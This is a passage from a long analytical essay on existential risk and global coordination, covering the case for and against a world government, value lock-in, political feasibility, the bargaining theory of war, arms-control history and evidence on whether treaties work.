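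*Dangers of Competent Governance* extends the point to culture. Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a major reason for the competition between societies that helped useful customs spread and harmful ones die out. This is nearly the opposite of Assadi's worry about an evolutionary future. Both can be right, since competition can strengthen a society while making its members worse off, as it did with early farming. People who care most about avoiding stagnation will tend to side with Hanson, and those who care most about living by values they have chosen with Assadi.

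### Whether a global state would create the dangers it was meant to prevent

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global government with the powers Bostrom describes would probably increase existential risk, even if the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true.

Tabarrok first argues that there is another solution, because free and rapid research can be safer than slow research under state control. In his version of Bostrom's urn of inventions, every black ball has an antidote among the white ones, as a vaccine is an antidote to a virus. If the urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first and perishing, while people who draw both together are safe. With more balls in the urn, drawing several at once still improves the chance that an antidote comes out no later than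 its black ball. If the antidote comes later, drawing faster shortens the wait.

He then says that a government that must never lose control would have to suppress dissent. He thinks at least 15% of the world's people would strongly resent the government, and killing that many would meet Bostrom's own threshold for devastation. It would hold back harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones, because a society that doesn't change is easier to rule. It would want dangerous technology for itself, such as nuclear weapons to deter rebels and an AI system to watch everyone. Every ambitious faction would try to capture it, whether or not that faction cared about existential risk.

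The argument is strongest on motives. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make some problems trivial to solve, because it could forbid states to use a dangerous technology destructively. Tabarrok replies that a government with the power to do something useful may not do it. Most states subsidise cars and fossil fuels, although they could stop and much of the harm falls on their own citizens. A global government that answered to similar interest groups might be no wiser.

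The argument about antidotes is less convincing. Tabarrok assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe, and infers that each danger must have an antidote. But he counts ideas about coordination as technologies, so the antidote to some dangers might be a global institution. He also argues that there are so many more white balls than black ones that each black ball must have a white one that counters it, but a large number of white balls doesn't guarantee this. Discovering an antidote also doesn't protect people immediately, because making enough vaccine for the world, for example, could take much longer than releasing a virus.

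This weakness matters because the case against a global state depends on how dangerous the world would be without one. If antidotes usually arrive in time, such a state is an unnecessary danger. But if they don't, and the hypothesis is true, devastation is extremely likely without a global state, and even a rather dangerous one might be the better risk. Tabarrok doesn't estimate either risk, so his conclusion about which is greater is a judgement.

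Tabarrok is also arguing against an extreme kind of government. A commenter objects that his essay presents measures Bostrom only analyses as ones he recommends, and 80,000 Hours also thinks it is a mistake to read Bostrom as advocating a global surveillance state. Tabarrok's historical examples come largely from regimes that massacred or starved their own people. They are weaker evidence about an elected federation, since in many democracies more than 15% of voters strongly oppose the government, and it doesn't kill them. Tabarrok accepts that more moderate global governance, such as monitoring nuclear technology, could reduce risk with little downside.

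### Ways to coordinate without a single point of failure

If the danger comes from losing every outside check, a world government might be designed to keep some of them. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain different societies within itself. In a federation, people could move between member states and compare how each was governed, which would restore much of what Cato fears losing. But a federal government strong enough to disarm a great power might also be strong enough to override its members, and its written limits would then hold only if it chose to obey them.

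The political scientist Daniel Deudney developed a theory of how to prevent this in *Bounding Power* (2007). He calls it "republican security theory" and argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. His remedy is to divide power so that those who hold it restrain one another. His main model is the American union from its founding until the Civil War. The states stopped acting as independent military powers but kept their militias and a large share of authority, while the central government had only a small army. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy between states intolerably dangerous, so he wants states to bind one another through deep arms control.

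This is the most direct reply to the fourth view, because it treats unchecked central power as half of the problem. The American example only partly supports it. The union kept states that distrusted one another from becoming rival military powers, but after about seventy years it broke down in a civil war that left the central government much stronger. Nearby European empires also gave the early union's members a reason to stay together. A worldwide union would have no outside enemy, which might make it less cohesive but would also deprive a would-be dictator of a common excuse for seizing emergency powers.

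A second approach is to create international bodies with narrow purposes. 80,000 Hours recommends research into which dangers need global action and which ones states can handle alone, so that global institutions take on no more than they must. But an agency with a purpose as narrow as controlling the world's most advanced AI systems might still become more powerful than any government. Such bodies would be safer if they could stop an activity but not direct it. Buterin, for example, proposes AI chips that need weekly permission from three international bodies. Someone who captured all three could halt the chips and do great economic harm, but could not use them to command an army.

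Strong multilateral coordination preserves the most checks, since each power keeps its own government and armed forces. If one power became a tyranny, the others could still shelter its exiles and resist its expansion. That independence would also let a country break an agreement, so the arrangement gives up some protection against arms races in return for protection against tyranny. The checks could weaken if the main powers were all dictatorships and agreed to help one another stay in power.

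Avoiding unification may not prevent a world government. One group might still take control by gaining a decisive technological lead, and Bostrom argues that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton, or to create one by force, can be costly and risky in some situations. Someone who expects power to become concentrated anyway therefore has a reason to want countries to agree on terms early, while several can still refuse bad ones.

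### Lock-in and the quality of the future

Tyranny is one example of a wider problem that longtermists call lock-in, in which a set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. The report *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make this technically feasible. Assadi, who draws on the report, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all human work more cheaply or more effectively than people can.

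Values change over time partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and their owners could keep many copies. Error-correcting software could preserve a detailed record of what the founders wanted, and a system whose goals began to drift could be reset to an earlier version. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it would be possible for institutions built this way to pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, provided that no outside power disrupts them. A singleton would meet that condition more easily than a state with strong rivals.

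The same methods could preserve a mediocre constitution as well as a free one. Even a democratic world government that was well protected from dictators might fix rules for settling space, or for the treatment of digital minds, that later generations would recognise as terrible mistakes but could no longer change.

William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, argue that people concerned with the long term should give such questions much more attention. MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does:

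expected value of the future = chance of survival × average value of the future if humanity survives

A modest improvement in the quality of the future can do more good than removing every risk to survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives achieves on average 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Multiplying these gives an expected value of 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise this only to 10%, while raising the average quality from 10% to 20% would raise it to 16%.

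The result depends on the 10%, which is as much a judgement about value as a forecast. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that a single moral error, repeated on a vast scale, could waste most of a future's potential value, even if that future looked wonderful to the people in it. Someone who thinks any free and prosperous future is nearly as good as the best one would choose a much higher figure and put survival first. If both quantities were 80%, the two problems would be equally large.

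The formula also shows how better coordination could be bad on balance. Suppose a world government would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 95% but lower the average quality of the surviving future from 50% to 40%, because it might lock in bad values. The expected value would then fall slightly, from 40% to 38%. If a better constitution kept the quality at 45%, the expected value would instead rise to nearly 43%.

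People who hold the fourth view should move some effort from preventing extinction to preventing permanent rule by a small group, and to limiting the powers of new global institutions before they exist. Both kinds of work can still count as existential risk reduction in Bostrom's sense. When 80,000 Hours wrote its profile of stable totalitarianism, it knew of nobody who worked solely on the problem, and estimated that somewhat related work received $10 million to $100 million a year. It thinks progress will be hard because past regimes were brought down by wars, resistance movements and the deaths of dictators, which few people can influence.

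Designing institutions may be more tractable, but its value depends on whether a world government is coming anyway. *Singleton* notes that a safeguard such as government transparency affects the decision to seek a world government only if that government would be worth having with the safeguard but not without it. The essay therefore advises researchers to leave such features aside and first compare the risk of tyranny with the reduction in other risks. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to campaign for unification, but if unification is expected whatever campaigners do, every safeguard that makes tyranny less likely is worth having, and the work becomes more urgent as a world government becomes more likely.

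## Whether low odds of agreement count against working for it

People who doubt that the main powers will ever coordinate often call the goal infeasible and conclude that nobody should spend time or money on it. They may mean that agreement probably won't happen, that it probably wouldn't happen even if governments tried, or that extra work would barely change the odds. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the nuclear powers will scrap their arsenals this century, a 90% chance that they would manage it if all of them sincerely tried, and a campaign that could raise the 2% to 2.1%. Someone deciding whether to pay for the campaign needs to know about the extra 0.1 points more than about the 2% or the 90%.

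### Ability, likelihood and who is trying

In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) argues that being unlikely to do something doesn't make a person unable to do it. He almost certainly won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he easily could. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but he denies that people escape a duty because they are unlikely to fulfil it. So if states could disarm and ought to, their predictable refusal is their own fault and doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

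This argument defends a moral standard, but a plan has to meet other tests. Estlund accepts that the likelihood of success matters when people choose a practical goal, and he warns that pursuing what will never happen can be wasteful or even disastrous. Part of an ideal arrangement may do harm without the rest. For example, perfectly impartial people might do better without schemes that let victims of injustice claim compensation, since such schemes can encourage selfish thinking, but abolishing them among people as they are might be a disaster. Similarly, even if a disarmed world would be better, a country could do great harm by giving up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs.

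Much recent political philosophy makes feasibility depend on what would happen if somebody tried. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft constraints, which only make success less likely. An outcome that would break a hard constraint is infeasible. Other outcomes are more or less feasible, depending on how likely the agent would be to achieve them by trying. No law of physics forbids a world government, so hard constraints rule out very little in this debate. The usual obstacles, such as military rivalry and national pride, are soft. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, stresses that people can overcome soft constraints, though it may take time.

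Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, therefore thinks degrees of feasibility are more useful than a yes or no. She defines the feasibility of an outcome O as:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

This is the probability of the outcome if an agent takes the available action most likely to bring it about. The formula assumes that the agent takes that action, because otherwise unwillingness alone would count as an excuse. It doesn't assume that anyone else cooperates, so other people's motives are soft constraints. She points out that Kim Jong-un could let North Koreans leave if he chose to, but Australia has little chance of taking them in because that depends on him.

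The answer therefore depends on whose project it is. Strong multilateral coordination might be highly feasible for all the main powers acting together, much less so for one government, and less again for a charity. But the main powers together are not yet an agent. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some way of making joint decisions. For example, a fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard before the grapes go bad, but a crowd of unwilling strangers can't, even if there are enough of them to do the work. For the same reason, she doesn't want to call the end of global poverty feasible merely because every country could do its part. The 90% in the disarmament example is thus less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that the states make a joint attempt, when their failure to act jointly is the problem.

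*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that accounts like this overlook whatever stops people from trying. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, thinks the word "feasible" has several uses. Someone assigning blame for a failure should ask what would have happened if those involved had tried, while someone allocating resources should ask what will probably happen, including whether anyone will try. He imagines activists against capital punishment who know that voters care about its cost and are unmoved by appeals to human dignity. It would be irresponsible for them to campaign on dignity, even if the voters deserve blame. A campaigner for arms control can likewise deplore a government's obsession with prestige and still design a treaty that caters to it.

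### What an extra push achieves

A forecast doesn't reveal how much effort would change, and neither does a measure of feasibility. Assadi defines the tractability of a risk as the level it would reach if nobody made an effort, minus the level it would reach with the best effort people could reasonably make. For a good outcome such as agreement, the order is reversed:

tractability = P(agreement | best effort) − P(agreement | no effort)

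If agreement has a 95% chance with the best effort and a 94% chance with none, it is very feasible, but the effort adds only one percentage point. If the chances are 5% and 1%, agreement isn't very feasible, but the effort adds four percentage points.

Assadi doubts that an effort to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve much, because people tend to worry more about such a future if they think leaders have little power to shape history. If they are right, their own attempts to shape it will probably fail too. Part of this argument also applies to coordination. If rivalry leaves governments almost no choice, a campaign for agreement has to overcome the same pressure. But if governments fail to agree because nobody knows how to inspect a laboratory without learning its secrets, research could help a lot.

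Assadi compares the best effort with none, but a donor usually adds to work already under way. A simple model of the donor's contribution uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. Suppose that a push of a certain size adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Its effect on the probability then depends on the starting point:

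| Chance before the push | Chance after it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

The same push raises the probability of agreement about 19 times as much when it starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%, and about 31 times as much as when it starts at 99%. Elections are similar. A thousand extra votes for a candidate change the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than a thousand, which is most likely when the race is expected to be close.

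Very high odds of agreement can therefore lower the priority of working for it as much as very low odds. If the chance of an agreement rises from 50% to 99%, that is good news, but it also gives campaigners less reason to keep working for one. In the earlier worked example, each percentage point was worth about 64v, so the push is worth about 41v at 1%, 780v at 50% and 25v at 99%. The 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 1.7v, 80v and 158v at the same odds. Leaving cost aside, the cut does more good than the push only when coordination is already about 94% likely or more.

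The model assumes that each push of 0.5 in log-odds costs the same. If hardly anybody works on an agreement, the first few researchers might move the log-odds by far more than that for the same money. Even within the model, a large effort at long odds achieves more per push than a small one. Starting from 1%, one push adds 0.6 percentage points, while six add about 16, or 2.6 each. Work on an agreement may therefore seem worthwhile to a large coalition even when it doesn't to a small donor.

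The curve is no guide when there is a tipping point. Suppose a treaty takes effect once ten states have joined, and staying out is then so disadvantageous that every other state joins too. Winning over the fourth state achieves almost nothing by itself, because nearly all the effect comes with the tenth. Someone who judged the campaign by its results at the fourth state might abandon it when it was on course to succeed. The curve can also be too optimistic, for instance when one leader has a veto and has already decided to use it.

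A 50% forecast can also mislead. A forecaster might give it because negotiations are finely balanced, or because they have no idea whether success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the push adds about 0.5 percentage points on average, instead of 12. So middling odds strengthen the case for effort only when they reflect a close contest. Forecasts about politics a century from now probably reflect ignorance more than a close contest.

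### What states could do and what they will do

An adviser also has to decide whose behaviour to take as given. Philosophers often approach this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) made famous. Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would never get round to writing it, which would be worse than declining and letting the editor ask someone else. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he could accept and write the review. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because he would not write it if he accepted.

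Actualism seems to contradict itself here, because it also implies that he ought to accept and then write, which he can't do if he declines. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after accepting, so the reason to decline would disappear. He can therefore do everything he ought to do. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they add that the right options to compare depend on the question. "Should he accept?" and "Should he accept and write?" can therefore have different answers.

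Governments can behave like Professor Procrastinate. Suppose a government is considering whether to join a ban on a dangerous kind of research. Joining and complying would be worth 100, and staying out and building defences would be worth 40. Joining and then cheating would be worth 0, because it would wreck a ban that others had relied on. A possibilist would advise the government to join, while an actualist who was sure it would cheat would advise it to stay out. Usually nobody is sure, in which case joining has the higher expected value if the chance of compliance is above 40%. The government could also raise that chance, perhaps by admitting inspectors whom its successors would find hard to expel.

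The dispute matters much less to outsiders. The editor should take Procrastinate's laziness as given and send the book to somebody else. A charity or a single government is in the same position when dealing with other states. Possibilists don't let people use their own future failings as an excuse, but it doesn't follow that we should count on others to act well. Lawford-Smith says it would be foolish to rely on someone to act well merely because they could, if nobody can influence them and there is no reason to think they will.

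So an adviser should tell a donor what states will probably do and how much the donor could change that, but tell the states what they could do. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood, whom Carey quotes, sees nothing odd in advising people to do something infeasible, as long as the adviser adds what they should do if they don't follow the advice. An adviser might tell a government to join the ban and keep to it, but to stay out if it is going to cheat.

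### Pessimism that confirms itself

Outsiders can't always treat states' behaviour as fixed, because forecasts may influence it. Suppose each of several states would gain 3 from a pact that they all keep, 2 from staying out, and nothing from joining a pact that the others desert. Each should join only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the others will. If every government believes a forecast of 60%, none of them joins, but if they all believe a forecast of 70%, they all join, even though their interests are the same in both cases.

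Carey warns that overly pessimistic forecasts can steer people towards less valuable outcomes, and that choosing these may make better ones difficult or impossible to reach later. He thinks the danger is especially great for unprecedented goals, and a world government would be one. Similarly, Lawford-Smith describes how someone who strongly believes that a partner won't do their share will arrange to manage without them, which leaves the partner with no share to do. Countries that build up their own defences because they expect no treaty may put one another in the same position.

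More optimism helps only when states want to cooperate if the others do. If a state could gain 4 by cheating on a pact that the others kept, confidence in the others would make cheating more tempting, and the pact would need inspections and penalties. An adviser who exaggerated the odds to encourage people might also persuade a country to disarm alone, the sort of disaster Estlund worries about. It would be more honest to publish two estimates of the chance of agreement, one as things stand and one if every government expected the others to join. A large gap between them would suggest that mistrust is the main obstacle.

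### Constraints that loosen with time

Greaves and colleagues remark that political constraints on feasibility weaken over very long periods. Lawford-Smith notes that a few hundred years ago someone might have asked whether ending slavery was feasible, and it has since proved to be. She compares such possibilities to learning a language. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today, but can enrol in a class now and speak it later.

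People can also work directly on making more things feasible. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, gives the example of a disease that nobody can eradicate because there is no vaccine. The wish to eradicate it is a good reason to fund vaccine research. Similarly, someone who thinks a treaty is out of reach might fund research on inspections that would make one more feasible. Hamlin adds that such research uses resources, and that goals that are feasible individually may not be feasible together.

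David Wiens, another philosopher, gives these limits more weight and argues that even apparently soft constraints rest on finite resources. Silva replies that the resources of the particular agent matter most. A small group of American volunteers may have to choose whether to campaign for healthcare reform or electoral reform, while a senator can help a healthcare bill just by voting for it. A reform that a charity lacks the resources to achieve may therefore be easy for a minister, and the charity's best contribution may be to persuade that minister.

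More time makes coordination more likely only if humanity survives. Suppose the main powers have a 5% chance per century of starting to coordinate effectively. With no risk of extinction, they would almost certainly do so eventually. But if every century until then carries a 20% risk of extinction, the chance that coordination comes first is only about 17%. At a 2% risk, it is about 71%. So the possibility that constraints will weaken is most reassuring to people who already think the danger is low. Some constraints may also never weaken, because a locked-in regime of the kind described earlier could make them permanent.

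Greaves and colleagues ask whether a long view favours designing ideal societies or open institutions that can take advantage of later improvements in values and knowledge. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, distinguish targeted from broad reforms, and urgent from patient ones. A ban on one kind of virus research would be targeted and urgent, while building trust in international courts would be broad and patient. If existential risk is 20% per century, the ban may deserve attention first even if it is less likely to succeed, because most of the courts' benefit might come too late. If the risk is much lower, patient work has time to produce results.

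### Very small chances of very large gains

If agreement could secure a vast future, even a tiny chance of it might seem to justify the effort. Thorstad faced a version of this argument when he discussed his doubts about the time of perils hypothesis with readers online. It holds that believers in astronomical value need to give the hypothesis only a small probability, perhaps one in a million. He agreed that, on many assumptions, such a probability would make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable.

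The assumptions have to be strong, however. In the worked example, if risk were certain to fall to 0.01% per century, the 10% cut would be worth 160v. A one-in-a-million chance of that fall adds only 0.00016v, much less than the 0.1v that the cut is worth without it. For such a small chance to add another 0.1v, the later risk would have to be below about one in six million per century. People who expect humanity to settle other star systems could accept a higher later risk, because each safe century would then contain far more lives.

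Thorstad also replied that a small probability still lowers the expected value of work on the far future. Suppose that the best work on the far future looks 10<sup>15</sup> times as valuable as the best work on the present. Someone who gives the time of perils a probability of 10<sup>-5</sup> has to reduce that advantage to 10<sup>10</sup>. They may have to divide it by ten because their moral theory could be wrong, and by ten again because the future could be bad. Thorstad calls this "shedding zeroes", and thinks it leaves open whether longtermism is true. The form of the time of perils hypothesis also matters, because the future is worth much less if risk falls but occasionally returns to today's level than if it stays low.

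He thinks the hypothesis also needs a positive argument, because it implies that risk has risen recently, will soon drop almost to nothing and then stay there forever, which is an unusual path for any quantity. He suggests that most people, without a specific reason to expect this path, would give it a probability below one in a million, perhaps below one in a billion.

One reader thought even one in 100,000 was badly miscalibrated and offered to bet $1 against Thorstad's $2,000 that within ten years Thorstad would think a time of perils more likely than not. Another reader objected that cultural pressure might explain such a change of mind better than evidence.

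Thorstad is right that a probability of one in a million needs an argument, however small it sounds. A convincing account of how states could end arms races and keep them ended would be such an argument, and it might restore several of the orders of magnitude that the estimate has lost.

Even a well-supported tiny probability might not be a good guide to action. Greaves and colleagues list it as an open question whether maximising expected value is right when a policy has a very small chance of a very large benefit. In a well-known problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. However unlikely the passer-by thinks this is, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

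The passer-by could refuse by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, but this causes trouble when many people work together. Suppose that raising the chance of agreement from 1% to 1.6% takes 10,000 people contributing equally. Each person then adds about six in ten million to the chance. If they all ignore probabilities below one in a million, nobody takes part and the 0.6-point increase is lost, even though it is far above the threshold.

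It would be more sensible to apply the threshold to the group's effect. The dispute would then not affect most arguments about coordination, because a 1% or even 0.1% chance of agreement is fairly ordinary. People routinely insure against less likely disasters. The dispute matters much more to someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion and campaigns anyway because the future could be so large. That person would need a reason to put the chance at one in a billion rather than one in a trillion, and no record of past agreements is long enough to provide one.

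## How far states have cooperated against extreme dangers

States eradicated smallpox together, but in eighty years of trying they have not abolished nuclear weapons. Nearly every government has said it wants to be rid of both. The difference lies largely in what a state could gain by breaking its promise and whether other states could catch it, and a theory about the causes of war helps explain why.

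### Why rational states fail to agree

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its likely result should usually prefer a similar settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 50 to the first state (0.6 × 100 − 10) and 30 to the second (0.4 × 100 − 10). Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70. A more destructive war widens that range, so a war that could end civilization should be the easiest to avoid.

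Rational states might still fail to reach a bargain for two reasons that Assadi borrows from Fearon. One is private information, which does the most harm because each state has a reason to exaggerate its strength and determination. If the second state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 40% to 70%, it will refuse anything less than 60. The first state still thinks it can get 50 by fighting, so it assumes the demand is a bluff. Revealing the weapon might resolve the disagreement, but it could also help the first state defend against it.

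The other reason is the inability to commit. Powell (2006) traces several forms of it to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would keep all of it. One state has a 60% chance of winning today, but its rival is about to finish a weapon that will cut that chance to 20% next year. A war still costs each side 10.

Fighting now is worth 590 to the first state and 390 to its rival. Dividing each year's yield 60 to 40 would give them 600 and 400, so both would prefer the split. But next year the rival could expect 710 from a war and only 360 from keeping its promise. It would demand new terms, leaving the first state at most 190 from the remaining nine years. Even if the rival gave up the entire first year's yield, the first state would get no more than 290 in total, so it attacks now. Better information would not help, because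 both sides already know everything relevant.

Arms treaties face the same two problems. Inspections can reveal whether a rival is cheating, but they can also expose military secrets. They do less to solve the commitment problem, since a state may comply for years and then leave once it has found a way to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligent AI and argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead next year would be in much the same position as the state in the example.

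Fearon's theory assumes that states are rational. Leaders who misjudge their chances, or who expect other people to bear the consequences, may reject a good bargain even when neither of the problems he describes arises.

### Five attempts at control

| Attempt | Cost of complying | Ease of catching cheats | Military gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high: giving up the bomb, or the chance of one | Hard without inspectors everywhere | Very large | No agreement |
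| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | High for some states, low for the five that kept their weapons | Fairly easy at declared sites, harder at secret ones | Large | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Hard, and the treaty has no inspectors | Uncertain | Wide membership and a huge Soviet violation |
| Smallpox eradication, 1967–1980 | About $300 million | Easy, because outbreaks are visible | None from leaving people infected | Complete success |
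| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Modest, because industry found substitutes | Fairly easy, through trade and air samples | None | Near-total phase-out |

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and inspect for secret ones. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards.

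Each side's proposal required the other to trust it at the most dangerous moment. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before knowing whether inspectors would ever get in. The Soviet project was also secret, and this private information made agreement even harder. Historians disagree about whether either government sincerely wanted a deal, but even sincere governments would have found one hard to reach. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

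The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the strongest states. Five of them kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members gave up the option of building any and accepted inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it today, probably in part because of the treaty, although American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is good evidence that rival great powers can cooperate to keep a weapon from other states, though it gives little reason to think they will give up the weapon themselves.

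The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons for all its members. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

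The convention still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American defence work and commercial secrets. This is an example of Fearon's information problem, and better diplomacy may not solve it, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty's wording is less of a problem. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal study, none of the main treaties in this area mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally take them to cover new technologies.

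Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, but no government gained anything by keeping the disease, so the two superpowers could cooperate against it during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Yet Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that the programme had also turned smallpox into a weapon, despite the government's promise not to.

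The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile as long as enough others joined. *Lessons for COP30* reports that the treaty has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances and treats it as a rare exception among environmental agreements. Cheating was also fairly visible. In 2018 scientists noticed rising emissions of one banned chemical. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

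Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. States can therefore agree to act on an uncertain danger if acting early is cheap and none of them gains an advantage over a rival by staying out. Military usefulness seems to be a greater obstacle than uncertainty. Engineered viruses are less attractive as weapons than nuclear bombs because they can infect the attacker's own people, but research on them is easier to hide. Advanced AI could be both very useful to militaries and hard to inspect, so the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a closer precedent for it than the Montreal Protocol.

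The record on military dangers is better than these five cases suggest. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. A 1987 treaty eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet missiles, and each country let the other's inspectors watch. Both countries gave up useful weapons, but each still had more than enough to destroy the other, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. A treaty that required states to abandon a weapon entirely would need much more trust, because a rival might be keeping some.

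### What treaties achieve on average

A few famous cases are a weak basis for generalising, so researchers led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, looked for every quantitative study of whether treaties work. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year search of 11 databases and 24,096 records that found 224 such studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically, and these covered 53 treaties, as a co-author told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?* More than 250,000 treaties exist, so the combined results cover a very small share of them.

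In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman describe how their team compared treaties in six policy areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. To put different outcomes on one scale, the team divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had two of the largest benefits among the social outcomes, one of them a reduction in child labour. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that nobody will punish them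 for breaking the terms.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by more governments tended to achieve less, perhaps because each government had to agree to the text and could weaken it.

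This fits Fearon's account, because a penalty can change whether a state will want to keep its promise later, while a report only shows that it hasn't. But the finding about oversight isn't a reason to avoid weapons inspections, because a foreign inspector counting missiles is very different from a government reporting on its own human rights record.

The results are also less relevant to existential risk than the study's title suggests. The team included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the American-Soviet agreements that cut the largest nuclear arsenals. States that sign a treaty may differ from those that don't in ways that statistical methods can't fully correct for. Studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from when the treaty took legal force found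 none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

### When a catastrophe has a known threshold

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties, since the researcher decides who faces which problem. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum, which represented a catastrophe. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

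There were four versions of the game, and ten groups played each:

| What the students knew | Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold but not the loss | 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss but not the threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
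| Neither | 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain most of the difference. When the threshold was 150, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the other nine to contribute their shares would lose €15 by contributing less, so keeping the pledge served the student's own interest as well as the group's.

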